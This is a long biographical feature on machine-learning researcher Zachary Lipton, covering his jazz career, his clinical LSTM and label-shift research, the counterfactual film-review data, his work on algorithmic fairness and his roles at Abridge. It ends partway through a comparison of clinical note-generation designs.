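# Zachary Lipton: From Jazz Saxophonist to Carnegie Mellon Professor and Abridge Technology Chief

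## From jazz in New York to a PhD in machine learning, up to 2017

Zachary Chase Lipton works on machine learning, in which programs learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules. He is a tenured associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he directs the Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab. He also advises Abridge, a company whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded medical visits. He was Abridge's chief technology officer until 2026, when the company appointed San Oo to the post (Abridge, 2026). A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Lipton had moved to a science advisory role after receiving tenure.

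### The saxophonist

Lipton comes from New Rochelle, a suburb of New York City, and took up the saxophone at eight, according to his biography on the jazz website All About Jazz. In a February 2021 podcast interview, Compass Datacenters' *The Uses and Ethics of AI*, he said he took lessons at the home of the saxophonist Branford Marsalis, who lived in the same town and had a son at Lipton's high school. In his last year of school, Lipton joined the New York Youth Symphony's first jazz orchestra and performed with Slide Hampton and Jimmy Heath.

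In the tradition he came from, players learned jazz from other players, not necessarily in a classroom, so he went to university for what he calls a "secular education". He studied mathematics and economics at Columbia by day and played at night. He kept up lessons with Marsalis and also studied with the saxophonists Steve Wilson and Bill McHenry. His Carnegie Mellon University faculty page, *Zachary Chase Lipton*, lists the degree as a BA in economics-mathematics, 2007.

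As a senior at Columbia, Lipton recorded and later self-released *First Steps*, an album of his own compositions. Some sources date it to 2007 and others to 2008, probably because he recorded it in the first year and released it in the second. He graduated in 2007, so he must have recorded it by about that spring, and All About Jazz's album listing gives 2008 as the release year. Lipton plays tenor saxophone, with Theo Crocker (the listing's spelling) on trumpet, Tobin Chodos on piano, Jeff Hanley on bass and Craig Weinrib on drums. The album has ten tracks, including three interludes.

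John Barron reviewed the debut album for the same site. His opening lines, on All About Jazz's *Zack Lipton* page, describe a city full of recent graduates competing at jam sessions, and he wonders how one more young tenor player could stand out. His answer is "artistic integrity" and a refusal to follow trends. He heard the speed of 1960s Wayne Shorter in "Flight" and the grace of Dexter Gordon in "March 1st" and "Waltz for Maya", and he credited Lipton with the "potential to develop into an original voice on the jazz scene".

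Lipton also played at Smoke and the Knitting Factory in New York and toured western France, where the newspaper *Sud Ouest* called him a "musical prodigy". These notices come from a promotional biography, which presumably selected favorable ones. The biography also describes his plan to escape the product cycle of the CD by continually publishing music, video, essays and sheet music on his own website.

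### California first, then a field

After Columbia he mostly played music, until health problems interrupted him. While he was recovering and short of money, he visited a pianist friend who was doing a PhD in composition at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Lipton did not want a doctorate in music, but he liked everything else about the life he saw there. He went back to New York, took the GRE (the usual American test for graduate admissions), broke his lease and drove across the country.

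By then he had decided to do a PhD but had not chosen a subject. He considered the life sciences, but in Weights & Biases' *Zack Chase Lipton — The Medical Machine Learning Landscape*, a 2020 interview with a company that makes tools for machine learning teams, he says he ruled out laboratory work because he was too old to spend ten years learning to pipette. That left computer science. He had taught himself some of it after college and enjoyed it, although by his own account he had not programmed for about seven years when he applied. That figure may be approximate, since DeepAI's *Zachary C Lipton*, a third-party profile, lists freelance software work from 2008 to 2010.

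Lipton seems to have been lucky in getting into the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). Its medical school had a biomedical informatics division with training money, and people there had been talking with the computer science department about sharing a student. Lipton's application suited them because he wanted to work on medicine. Health experiences earlier in his life, which he calls "pretty devastating", had left him asking whether better inference from data could guide medical decisions. In 2020 he still described that question as the motive that organises his work.

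Lipton began his doctorate in 2013, about ten years before Abridge (2023) announced his appointment as chief scientific officer in February 2023. The Org's *Zachary Lipton*, a third-party profile, dates an earlier advisory role to 2019, six years into his research career. Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Lipton*, an expert profile for journalists, gets this chronology wrong. Its summary of a *Fortune* feature says that Lipton gave up life as a professional saxophonist "to join Rao", meaning Shiv Rao, the cardiologist who founded Abridge. The feature itself, Garfinkle's (2025) *For Shiv Rao, practicing doctor and founder of $2.75 billion AI startup*, makes no such claim and describes a machine learning professor who had already put music aside. When Garfinkle asked whether he ever stops being an artist, Lipton replied that an artist is "someone with a voice, someone with commitments about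 creativity and agency", a definition that can include people who build software.

### Why a newcomer could catch up

Lipton entered the field just as deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, was displacing much of what older researchers knew. A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes its output to the next layer. To train the network, a researcher runs examples with known answers through it, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of these adjustments, the network may do well on examples that were not in the training data.

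Lipton called the sudden rise of deep learning a "great leveling event". Before it, kernel machines, an older family of methods with a demanding mathematical theory, dominated the research he would have had to master. He told Weights & Biases that he could not have become a leading expert in three or four years then. With deep learning, nobody had much of a head start, and for two or three years a good share of the useful next steps required neither great engineering nor deep mathematics. He also had not built a reputation on the older methods. A person could pick an area such as healthcare and soon be among the first to apply the new tools to it.

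This account is modest and probably fair, but it leaves out that he chose medicine before he chose his tools. His first project at San Diego used no deep learning. The US National Institutes of Health tags medical articles with terms from a large controlled vocabulary, so that people compiling a systematic review can find everything on a subject. Lipton worked on predicting those tags automatically. There were about 27,000 tags, and the program had to make a yes-or-no decision on each one for every article, efficiently. It used linear models, which score a label by adding up weighted features of the text. By 2020 the problem seemed "quaint" to him, because language models routinely chose among hundreds of thousands of words.

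A tagger of this kind produces scores, and someone has to decide how high a score must be for the label to apply. Lipton published a 2014 paper on that choice, *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure*, with Balakrishnan Narayanaswamy and Charles Elkan, one of his advisers. F1, which appears again in the work that made Lipton well known, combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the model finds).

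### Learning to diagnose

Around 2013 and 2014, most of the attention in deep learning went to images. Lipton was more interested in sequences, because a hospital stay produces one as staff admit a patient and then take and update measurements. An ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed size. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, combining each new input with its internal state from the previous step, so the same weights can handle a stay of twelve hours or two months. Researchers were getting good results with recurrent networks on language, where the data is an orderly series of words. Lipton and David Kale, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California whom he had met at a symposium on machine learning for healthcare, wondered whether the method would work on messier data.

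They tried it with Elkan and Randall Wetzel of Children's Hospital Los Angeles. *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lipton, Elkan and colleagues, 2015) presents the first test of this type of network on many kinds of clinical measurements at once. The paper lists Lipton and Kale as equal contributors and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2016.

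The data came from 10,401 stays in the hospital's paediatric intensive care unit. Each stay had up to 13 measured variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood glucose, urine output and the Glasgow coma scale, which rates how responsive a patient is. Doctors had assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 429. Many codes were rare, so the team kept the 128 most common, each occurring more than 50 times. A child could have several codes, with an average of 2.28 in the test data.

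#### Gaps that the clock creates

These measurements vary widely in frequency. Equipment records the heart rate continuously, a doctor notes the coma score on rounds, and a blood test may happen once a day or never. But a recurrent network needs a value for every variable at every time step. The team used one-hour steps, and the table below illustrates the result with invented figures.

| Hour | Heart rate (readings → mean) | Coma score | Blood glucose, mg/dL |
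|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 118, 122, 126 → 122 | 14 | empty → 95, filled backward |
| 9–10 | 124, 130 → 127 | empty → 14, filled forward | empty → 95, filled backward |
| 10–11 | 131, 135, 139 → 135 | 11 | 95 |
| 11–12 | 128, 132 → 130 | empty → 11, filled forward | empty → 95, filled forward |

Some cells in this patient's hourly grid are empty because staff do rounds and run lab tests less than once an hour. Heart rate is measured more often, so several readings fall into the same cell. Lipton and colleagues averaged all readings within an hour, carried the last known value forward into empty hours, and filled the hours before a first measurement with that measurement. If a variable was missing entirely, they entered a value that clinicians consider normal, reasoning that doctors often skip a test when they expect nothing unusual.

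Each repair has a drawback. In the invented example, the coma score falls from 14 to 11 somewhere between two rounds, and forward filling puts the whole drop at ten o'clock. Backward filling is worse, because it gives the network at eight o'clock a blood result that nobody had until ten. Lipton and his co-authors accept backward filling for classifying a completed stay but rule it out for forecasting. They also concede that filling discards when staff took measurements, and that entering a normal value erases the difference between a healthy result and no result. In the 2020 interview, Lipton mentioned another design that used one step per observation, with the time since the last observation as an extra input, but it worked less well on their data. For later work, the paper proposes adding an indicator variable that marks which values are real. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel published a paper on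 modelling missing data the next year.

#### The network

The network was an LSTM, short for long short-term memory, a recurrent design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Simple recurrent networks have trouble linking events that lie many steps apart. An LSTM adds memory cells, and the core of one fits in two lines:

sₜ = fₜ · sₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the content of the cell at hour t, gₜ is the candidate new content, and hₜ is the cell's output. The three gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes each hour from the current input and its previous output. When the forget gate f is near 1 and the input gate i is near 0, the cell keeps its old content almost unchanged, so a reading from Monday can still affect the output on Thursday.

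That still left a practical difficulty. If the network produces its diagnoses only at the end of the stay, the error signal has to travel back through hundreds of hourly steps to adjust what happened at the start. The team's remedy was target replication: they asked for the full set of diagnoses at every hour during training and used this loss:

loss = α · (average loss over all hours) + (1 − α) · (loss at the final hour)

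The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the intermediate answers count. In testing, only the final answer counts. The authors also tried giving later hours more weight, which had helped other researchers with video and text, but this did worse on most measures. They explain that a child with asthma often arrives in a severe state and then stabilises under treatment, so the revealing evidence may come early.

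The network was also at risk of memorising its training data, because about ten thousand cases is a small number for deep learning. To limit this, the team used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units between layers at each training step. They also tried using the 301 discarded diagnoses as extra training targets, which reduced memorisation but did not improve the best model overall.

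#### The scores

The main baselines were logistic regression, a standard statistical method in clinical research, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary non-recurrent neural network. Each received either raw data from the first and last six hours of the stay or 143 hand-designed features, such as each variable's minimum, maximum and slope. Another baseline ranked diagnoses by how common they were, without using patient data. The team trained all models on 80% of the stays, using 10% for tuning and the remaining 10%, roughly 1,040 stays, for testing.

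| Model | Micro AUC | Macro AUC | Micro F1 | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest diagnoses first | 0.7128 | 0.5000 | 0.1346 | 0.0788 |
| Logistic regression, hand-made features | 0.8285 | 0.7644 | 0.2502 | 0.1087 |
| MLP, raw data | 0.8375 | 0.7770 | 0.2698 | 0.1096 |
| MLP, hand-made features | 0.8551 | 0.8030 | 0.2930 | 0.1170 |
| LSTM, plain | 0.8241 | 0.7573 | 0.2450 | 0.1047 |
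| LSTM, dropout and target replication | 0.8560 | 0.8075 | 0.2938 | 0.1172 |
| Best LSTM and best MLP, higher score of the two | 0.8643 | 0.8194 | 0.3035 | 0.1218 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The macro version averages over the 128 diagnoses. The micro version pools all of them, which is how a method that uses no information about the patient can reach 0.71. Precision at 10 is the share of correct diagnoses among the model's ten best guesses. Since the average child had 2.28 diagnoses, the highest possible score is 0.228, and the LSTM's 0.117 means a list of ten contained about half of the true ones.

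Lipton and colleagues write that the LSTM outperforms strong baselines. Its best version beats the best MLP on every measure in the table, but by only 0.0009 in micro AUC, and the results have no margins of error. With a test set of this size, that difference is better read as a tie. The plain LSTM scored below logistic regression with hand-made features, so the design needed both additions to compete. More interesting is that the network matched the MLP using only hourly series, without the 143 features designed by experts. Combining the two models improved every measure, which suggests that they were detecting different patterns. For instance, the LSTM did much better on intracranial hypertension, and the MLP on septic shock.

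Performance also varied widely between illnesses. The LSTM detected three quarters of the test cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, with no false alarms. It detected the same share of acute respiratory distress syndrome cases, but only about a third of its positive predictions for that illness were correct.

#### "Probably not"

The doctors who assigned the codes had examined the children, read their histories and ordered tests whose results the network never received. A high score therefore shows that the network agreed with those doctors, but it cannot show that the network diagnoses better than they do. Lipton and his coauthors acknowledge this. A fairer comparison would have given other clinicians only the 13 series, but it would have been too expensive and would not have helped any patients.

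Lipton went further in the 2020 interview. He said that in an emergency, a list of the ten most likely conditions might stop a doctor from overlooking one. But when asked, in effect, whether the system was useful for the patients it had been built on, he answered, "I think probably not." Many of their diagnoses were already known, and the network had shown that it could recover them from the measurements. He gave the extreme example of a doctor who orders a test for Lyme disease and gets a positive result. A program that then diagnoses Lyme disease has done nothing difficult, because the hard part was deciding what to test for when there was no data yet on the patient.

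The criticism also applies to other diagnostic models trained on hospital records, because those records depend on what staff chose to measure. But it doesn't affect the technical result. In 2015 it was unclear whether recurrent networks could extract a signal from irregular clinical data at all, and this work gave good reason to think they could.

### Internships and thesis

Lipton also worked in industry during his doctorate. DeepAI lists a research internship at Microsoft's laboratory in Bangalore in 2014, a job as a machine learning scientist at Amazon in 2015 and another Microsoft internship in 2016. The Org lists the same employers and years. From 2014 to 2016 he was a contributing editor at KDnuggets, a data science website, where he wrote about recent machine learning research. He founded his blog, Approximately Correct, around the time of the second Microsoft internship.

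He finished his PhD in 2017 with a broad thesis, *Learning from Temporally-Structured Human Activities Data*. The University of California lists Julian McAuley and Charles Elkan as his advisers. In the abstract, Lipton argues that deep learning had succeeded mostly on large, clean datasets with a well-defined goal, whereas data about human activity is noisy, expensive and full of gaps, and it is often unclear what a system should optimise.

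The clinical work is the first of six contributions. Another is a network that forecasts how long an operation will take and how uncertain that forecast is, so it can give a narrow range for a routine procedure and a wide range for an unpredictable one. In finance, he used recurrent networks to predict company fundamentals, the accounting figures behind a share price, to guide investment. Two more contributions concern reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. One speeds up the training of dialogue systems by improving how they choose what to try, and the other reduces the number of catastrophic mistakes a program makes while learning.

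The last contribution is critical writing, including a much-discussed 2016 paper, on fairness in automated decisions and on interpretability, or whether people can understand what a model does. By the time he submitted the thesis, Lipton was on his way to Amazon AI and a faculty post at Carnegie Mellon.

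## Research at Amazon AI and Carnegie Mellon, from 2017

After San Diego, Lipton became a visiting scientist at Amazon AI, probably in 2017. He became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in January 2018, according to The Org, and a paper he posted that February lists both employers. His biography at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute that featured him in a December 2020 podcast, still mentions the Amazon post, so he seems to have kept it for about three years or longer.

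His main appointment was in the Tepper School of Business, in machine learning and operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as scheduling and allocation. According to the machine learning podcast TWIML, he was also affiliated with the Machine Learning Department and the Heinz school of public policy. He held the BP Junior Chair by the time of his Carnegie Council biography. He was still an assistant professor when Abridge hired him in February 2023, and later became the Raj Reddy Associate Professor of Machine Learning. His tenure was reported in May 2026, though the university may have decided earlier.

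### A textbook that runs

During his Amazon years, Lipton also co-wrote a textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021). Its other authors, Mu Li and Alexander Smola, worked with him at Amazon AI. In the preface, the four authors thank Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing division, for the time and resources that made the book possible. They wrote the first version for MXNet, a deep learning framework that Amazon backed.

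Lipton and his co-authors complained that online code examples showed how to build a network but seldom why anyone would build it that way, while textbooks explained the ideas but left readers to work out the code. So they wrote the book as Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text, equations and code that a reader can run and change. They often build a method twice, once from scratch and once in a few lines with a standard library. They introduce mathematics when an example needs it, and admit that readers must therefore sometimes use a tool on trust and learn later why it works.

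The full edition has more than 1,100 pages, and hundreds of people contributed to the English and Chinese drafts. Starting in July 2021, the authors rebuilt it around PyTorch, the framework most researchers had come to prefer. It is free online, and the ACMI Lab says it has millions of readers, so it has almost certainly reached more people than any of Lipton's papers.

### The lab

Lipton's group at Carnegie Mellon studies how to make machine learning robust when conditions change. It also works on clinical medicine, language and the effects of machine learning on society, and often tries to use knowledge of cause and effect without giving up deep learning. Lipton's entry on the lab's website lists his research interests as "Pickled Herring, Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence". Frequent co-authors include Saurabh Garg, Divyansh Kaushik, Danish Pruthi and Helen Zhou. Kundan Krishna worked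 with Lipton on summarising conversations between doctors and patients, which is close to what Abridge sells. Jennifer Hsia, a doctoral student whom Lipton and Aarti Singh advised jointly, joined after working on machine learning for neuroscience. Sina Fazelpour came from the philosophy department.

The newest papers on that website are from 2024. The list may be out of date, since the same page still gives Lipton's title as chief technology officer of Abridge.

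### When the patients change

Researchers fit a model to past cases and rely on future cases coming from the same population. Distribution shift is what happens when they do not. To describe it, let x stand for what the model sees, such as a chest X-ray, and y for the label it should predict, such as pneumonia. There are two ways to write the probability of a pair in the training data:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

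The vertical bar means "given", so p(y|x) is the probability of an illness given the X-ray, and p(x|y) is the distribution of X-rays among people with that illness. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. Under label shift, the frequency of the labels p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, adds concept shift, in which p(y|x) itself changes.

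Label shift suits many medical problems because diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic raises the number of people with pneumonia, but their symptoms may stay much the same. The probability that someone with a cough has pneumonia rises, so a method that assumes covariate shift would be wrong to hold that probability fixed.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate the problem of label shift with a pneumonia detector trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the illness. In January, it flags 5% of patients. Since the model is the same, the patient population must have changed. But the true rate is probably not 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to classify doubtful cases as negative. The hospital has plenty of new X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses for them.

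#### Solving for the missing rate

The solution starts from the model's known mistakes. If ill patients look the same at both hospitals, the model will catch the same share of them at both, and it will also raise false alarms for the same share of healthy patients. That leaves the numbers of ill and healthy patients as the only unknowns. In matrix form, the estimate is

w = C⁻¹μ

- μ is a list of how often the model gives each answer on the new, unlabelled data.
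- C is the confusion matrix from labelled training data that the team held back. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model answers i and the true label is j.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.
- w is a list of weights, one per label. Each weight is the label's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the training data.

Suppose that 10% of patients at the training hospital are ill, and that the classifier has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of ill patients, and a false positive rate of 10%. Then C looks like this:

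| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| Not flagged | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 |

At a new hospital the classifier flags 38% of patients, so μ is (0.38, 0.62). The weights have to satisfy two equations:

0.08 · w(ill) + 0.09 · w(healthy) = 0.38

0.02 · w(ill) + 0.81 · w(healthy) = 0.62

The solution is 4 for ill patients, whose share is 40% compared with 10% at the old hospital, and 2/3 for healthy ones, whose share is 60% compared with 90%. With only two labels, a shortcut gives the prevalence directly: (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 40%.

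The shift also raises the share of flagged patients who are ill, from 8 in 17 (47%) at the training hospital to 32 in 38 (84%) at the new one. To adapt the classifier, the team retrains it on the old data with these weights, so that a mistake on an ill patient counts four times as much as before and a mistake on a healthy one counts two thirds as much.

The classifier does not need to be especially accurate. It can be biased or overconfident, provided its errors are known and stable. The method can handle images that earlier techniques could not because it reduces an X-ray with many thousands of pixels to a single prediction before doing any statistics.

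#### Where it breaks down

The arithmetic depends on the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. If the two are equal, the classifier flags ill and healthy patients equally often, the shortcut divides by zero and C has no inverse. A small difference is nearly as bad because it magnifies errors in the share of flagged patients. In the example, an error of one percentage point in that share moves the estimated prevalence by about 1.4 points. If sensitivity were 15% instead of 80%, the same error would move the estimate by 20 points.

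Every illness at the new hospital must also have appeared in the training data, because reweighting cannot create examples of a missing disease. The estimated weight for a rare label can be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero.

The most dangerous failure produces a plausible but wrong answer. If the new hospital's scanner made the illness harder to see and sensitivity fell to 60%, a flag rate of 38% would mean that 56% of patients were ill, but the method would still report 40%. The flag rate would not reveal the error. The paper suggests reweighting the old X-rays and testing whether they then resemble the new ones, which can expose a bad assumption but cannot correct the estimate.

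Lipton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs, creating the shift by changing how often each class appeared. With the digits, they removed some of the fives from the training data and tested whether they could detect the change from the model's answers. When half the fives were missing, this worked better than a leading method that compared the images directly. A rival method for estimating the weights became too slow beyond about 8,000 examples, while theirs kept improving with more data. These are good results for a simple technique, but the researchers designed the experiments so that p(x|y) stayed fixed, and hospitals cannot guarantee that it will.

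After submitting the paper, Lipton and his coauthors learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of its central idea, the estimator, in 1966, in work on comparing diagnostic tests. They added a proof of how large the estimator's error could be and made it work with modern, high-dimensional data. They named gradual change over time as the next problem, and Carnegie Mellon University lists a later paper by Lipton on label shift that happens continuously.

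Researchers still use the distinction. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on decision systems built from language models, cites the 2018 work. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests systems that answer a request only when they are confident enough. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting with the exact frequencies restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct outcomes changed while the inputs looked the same, reweighting the inputs could not help, and the researchers needed fresh labels.

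### Rewriting film reviews

A model can also fail by learning the wrong patterns from representative data. In 2018 Kaushik and Lipton found that some question-answering programs could match their published scores without seeing the question, or without seeing the passage that contained the answer. The programs had learned patterns that happened to go with correct answers. Statistics alone gives no reason to reject such patterns, because training rewards correlations that predict the label.

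For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton took 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 65 cents per review to reverse its verdict. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only the necessary changes. One turned a "thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. Another changed the description of a scene in a sports film from the worst to the "wildest" and raised the score from 3 stars to 8.

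After discarding failures, the team had 2,440 pairs of reviews: 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. The data, including that for a second experiment on sentence pairs, cost $10,778.14. The team thanked Abridge, among other organisations, for supporting their wider research.

In the original data, the word "horror" appeared more often in negative reviews than in positive ones, so a simple model treated it as a sign of a bad film. "Romantic" counted in a film's favour. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre when they reversed the verdict, so each word now appeared in both a positive and a negative version of the same review. Once the researchers combined the original and revised reviews, neither word predicted the verdict.

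The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the five models they tested. The linear model weighs individual words. The Bi-LSTM is a version of Lipton's earlier recurrent network that reads text in both directions. BERT is a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Linear: original / rewritten | Bi-LSTM: original / rewritten | BERT: original / rewritten |
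|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

The linear model scored 51% on rewritten reviews, about what a coin toss would, and training it on eleven times as much ordinary data barely helped. Adding 1,700 rewritten reviews to the training data raised its score to 87%. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the same pool of workers wrote both the training and the test rewrites, and a model could learn their habits. BERT could distinguish an original from a rewrite 77% of the time.

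Tests on other kinds of writing are therefore more convincing. With the same amount of training data, the mixed set raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon product reviews, and from 55.3% to 68.7% on Twitter posts. The mixed set did worse in only one of the fifteen comparisons across Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, by less than a point.

BERT needed the rewritten reviews least. It scored 82.2% on them without having trained on any, and its gains on the other sites were about 4 to 5 points. The authors suggest that it had been pretrained on enough text that the false patterns no longer held. This weakens the case for paying people to rewrite reviews as pretrained models improve. But BERT still struggled to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and its accuracy on that task fell from 72.2% to 39.7% when workers had rewritten the first sentence.

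Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) later questioned the instruction to change as little as possible as well. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, they found that small edits produce simplistic changes. They had a language model write looser variations, and in some settings training on these produced better sentiment classifiers than training on the hand-written versions.

### Fairness in an unfair world

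The lab's work on fairness reflects a similar suspicion of quick statistical fixes. Many researchers had tried to make automated decisions fair by choosing a measure of equality between groups and training a model to satisfy it. One such measure, demographic parity, requires a model to approve the same share of each group. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue that relying on such measures in this way repeats a mistake political philosophers had already identified.

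Philosophers call this approach ideal theory. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society, measures how far the real one falls short, and recommends whatever closes the gap. But the same gap can have different causes. White students differ in their representation at American universities from both Black and East Asian students, and a parity measure counts both differences as the same kind of violation. The difference with Black students arose from discrimination against them, while the difference with East Asian students arose despite discrimination against them, so a policy that ignores this history may do harm.

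In 2018, Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley studied algorithms that may not consider an applicant's gender but must admit men and women at equal rates. Such an algorithm can meet both requirements only by rewarding traits that women are more likely to have. Using graduate admissions data from a computer science programme, they found that it favoured applicants in subfields that already attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This equalised the overall admission rates but left women applying to study machine learning worse off than before.

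Equality between groups also misses some injustices. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant without reading the files treats all groups alike but wrongs many individuals. And a measured gap does not show who should act. If schools discriminate and an employer then hires based on education, the gap appears in the employer's data, but deciding how much of it the employer must correct requires a moral argument.

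Fazelpour and Lipton use this to reinterpret well-known theorems proving that several fairness measures generally cannot hold at once. They take the theorems to mean that one decision-maker, who controls only their own predictions, cannot immediately undo the inequality that a whole society produced. This is a more modest reading than that of some readers, who concluded that fairness is impossible. Fazelpour and Lipton also warn that companies can use a parity score as proof of fairness, and cite a hiring firm that advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity.

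They recommend instead starting from an actual complaint, finding its cause, and asking who has the power and the duty to change it. Ideals remain useful as hypotheses about what might help, but people should revise the ones that fail in practice.

An obvious objection is that this is very hard to do. A bank can calculate a parity measure in an afternoon, and a regulator can check it. A causal account of racial inequality in lending could take years and still leave experts divided, while the bank has to keep approving or refusing loans. A company that would rather not be measured might even prefer a demanding standard with no procedure. Fazelpour and Lipton acknowledge part of the difficulty, saying that in practice their approach will require human thought about each situation for the foreseeable future. They also accept that parity measures are useful for spotting disparities that deserve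 investigation.

That concession addresses the worry about abandoning measurement, but the bank still doesn't know what to do next. They make a strong case that a parity score doesn't prove fairness, and the admissions example is nearly enough to establish it. Their alternative is still closer to a research programme than a method. In 2021 they worked on one part of it with Jessica Dai, in a paper on fair machine learning when only some decision-makers comply.

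## Abridge, from scientific adviser to technology chief and back

For most of his time at Carnegie Mellon, Lipton also worked with Abridge. Shiv Rao started the Pittsburgh company in 2018, while he was investing in health technology for the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). When Abridge hired Lipton in 2023, Rao said they had met five years earlier, which was about when the company began.

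Lipton became an adviser to Abridge in 2019, according to *Abridge* (Ayyagari and Sundar, 2025), a company profile for investors. Abridge announced him as chief scientific officer, in charge of research and machine learning, on 14 February 2023. By March 2024 he was also chief technology officer, and the profile dates both appointments to 2023. *How Abridge Uses AI to Help Doctors Spend More Time With Patients* (2025), an interview by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, still gives him both titles. He returned to advising in May 2026.

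### Founder or recruit?

Sources disagree on whether Lipton is a co-founder. Ayyagari and Sundar name three founders: Rao, the speech recognition researcher Florian Metze, and Sandeep Konam, a product manager at UPMC's investment arm. The 2023 announcement calls Rao a co-founder and Lipton a "long-time advisor".

Abridge later changed its wording. Its June 2025 notice *Barrchives Podcast* introduces Lipton as "CTO and Co-Founder", and its *Hallucinations Webinar* (2025) calls both men co-founders. Two podcast pages, Bloomberg Intelligence's *Abridge Moving AI From Scribing to Clinical Workflows* and Building With AI's *How Abridge Scaled to a $5.3B Valuation*, also use the co-founder title. In *Interview with Shiv Rao, CEO of Abridge*, Polevikov and Koshykov (2026) say that Rao founded the company in 2018 "alongside Zach Lipton". Four days earlier, Abridge had called Rao "CEO and Founder".

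The 2023 announcement deserves the most weight, because a company hiring one of its co-founders would have good reason to mention it. Lipton was probably not a founder in 2018, and Abridge seems to have given him the title later. His claim to an early role in the company rests on his lab's research with Abridge's data.

### From conversation to clinical note

American doctors usually write up a visit as a SOAP note, which has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment (usually the diagnosis) and plan. Kundan Krishna, Lipton and their co-authors wanted software to draft these notes from transcripts. They had transcripts of 6,862 real visits, mostly to cardiologists and family doctors, with the names removed. A typical visit lasted about ten minutes, and its transcript was 1,500 words long. Abridge paid for trained annotators to write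 the notes and mark which utterances supported each sentence.

These marks proved very useful. In *Extracting Structured Data from Physician-Patient Conversations By Predicting Noteworthy Utterances*, Krishna, Pavel and colleagues (2020) began with a smaller task, predicting which of 15 common diagnoses were relevant to a visit. Their language model, a version of BERT trained on clinical text, could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the team had to cut each conversation into chunks and average the results, which mixed important remarks with small talk.

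They therefore trained another model to predict which utterances an annotator would cite as evidence for a diagnosis, and gave the diagnosis model only those. The diagnosis model's F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.70. It reached 0.85 with the utterances that annotators had marked, which suggests that finding the evidence was a large part of the problem. Searching the transcript for the names of diseases scored 0.58, almost as high as the language model scored on the full conversation.

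#### Writing one sentence at a time

The next step was to generate the whole note, which averaged 27 sentences in up to 15 subsections. *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020) compared four designs that do progressively more sorting before writing. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a draft shares with the human note, on a scale of 0 to 100.

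| Design | Sorting | Writing | Best ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2Note | None | Whole note at once | 49.6 |
| Ext2Note | Picks out noteworthy utterances | Whole note at once | 50.5 |
| Ext2Sec | Picks them out for each subsection | One subsection at a time | 56.0 |
| Cluster2Sent | Also groups them within each subsection | One sentence per group | 57.5 |

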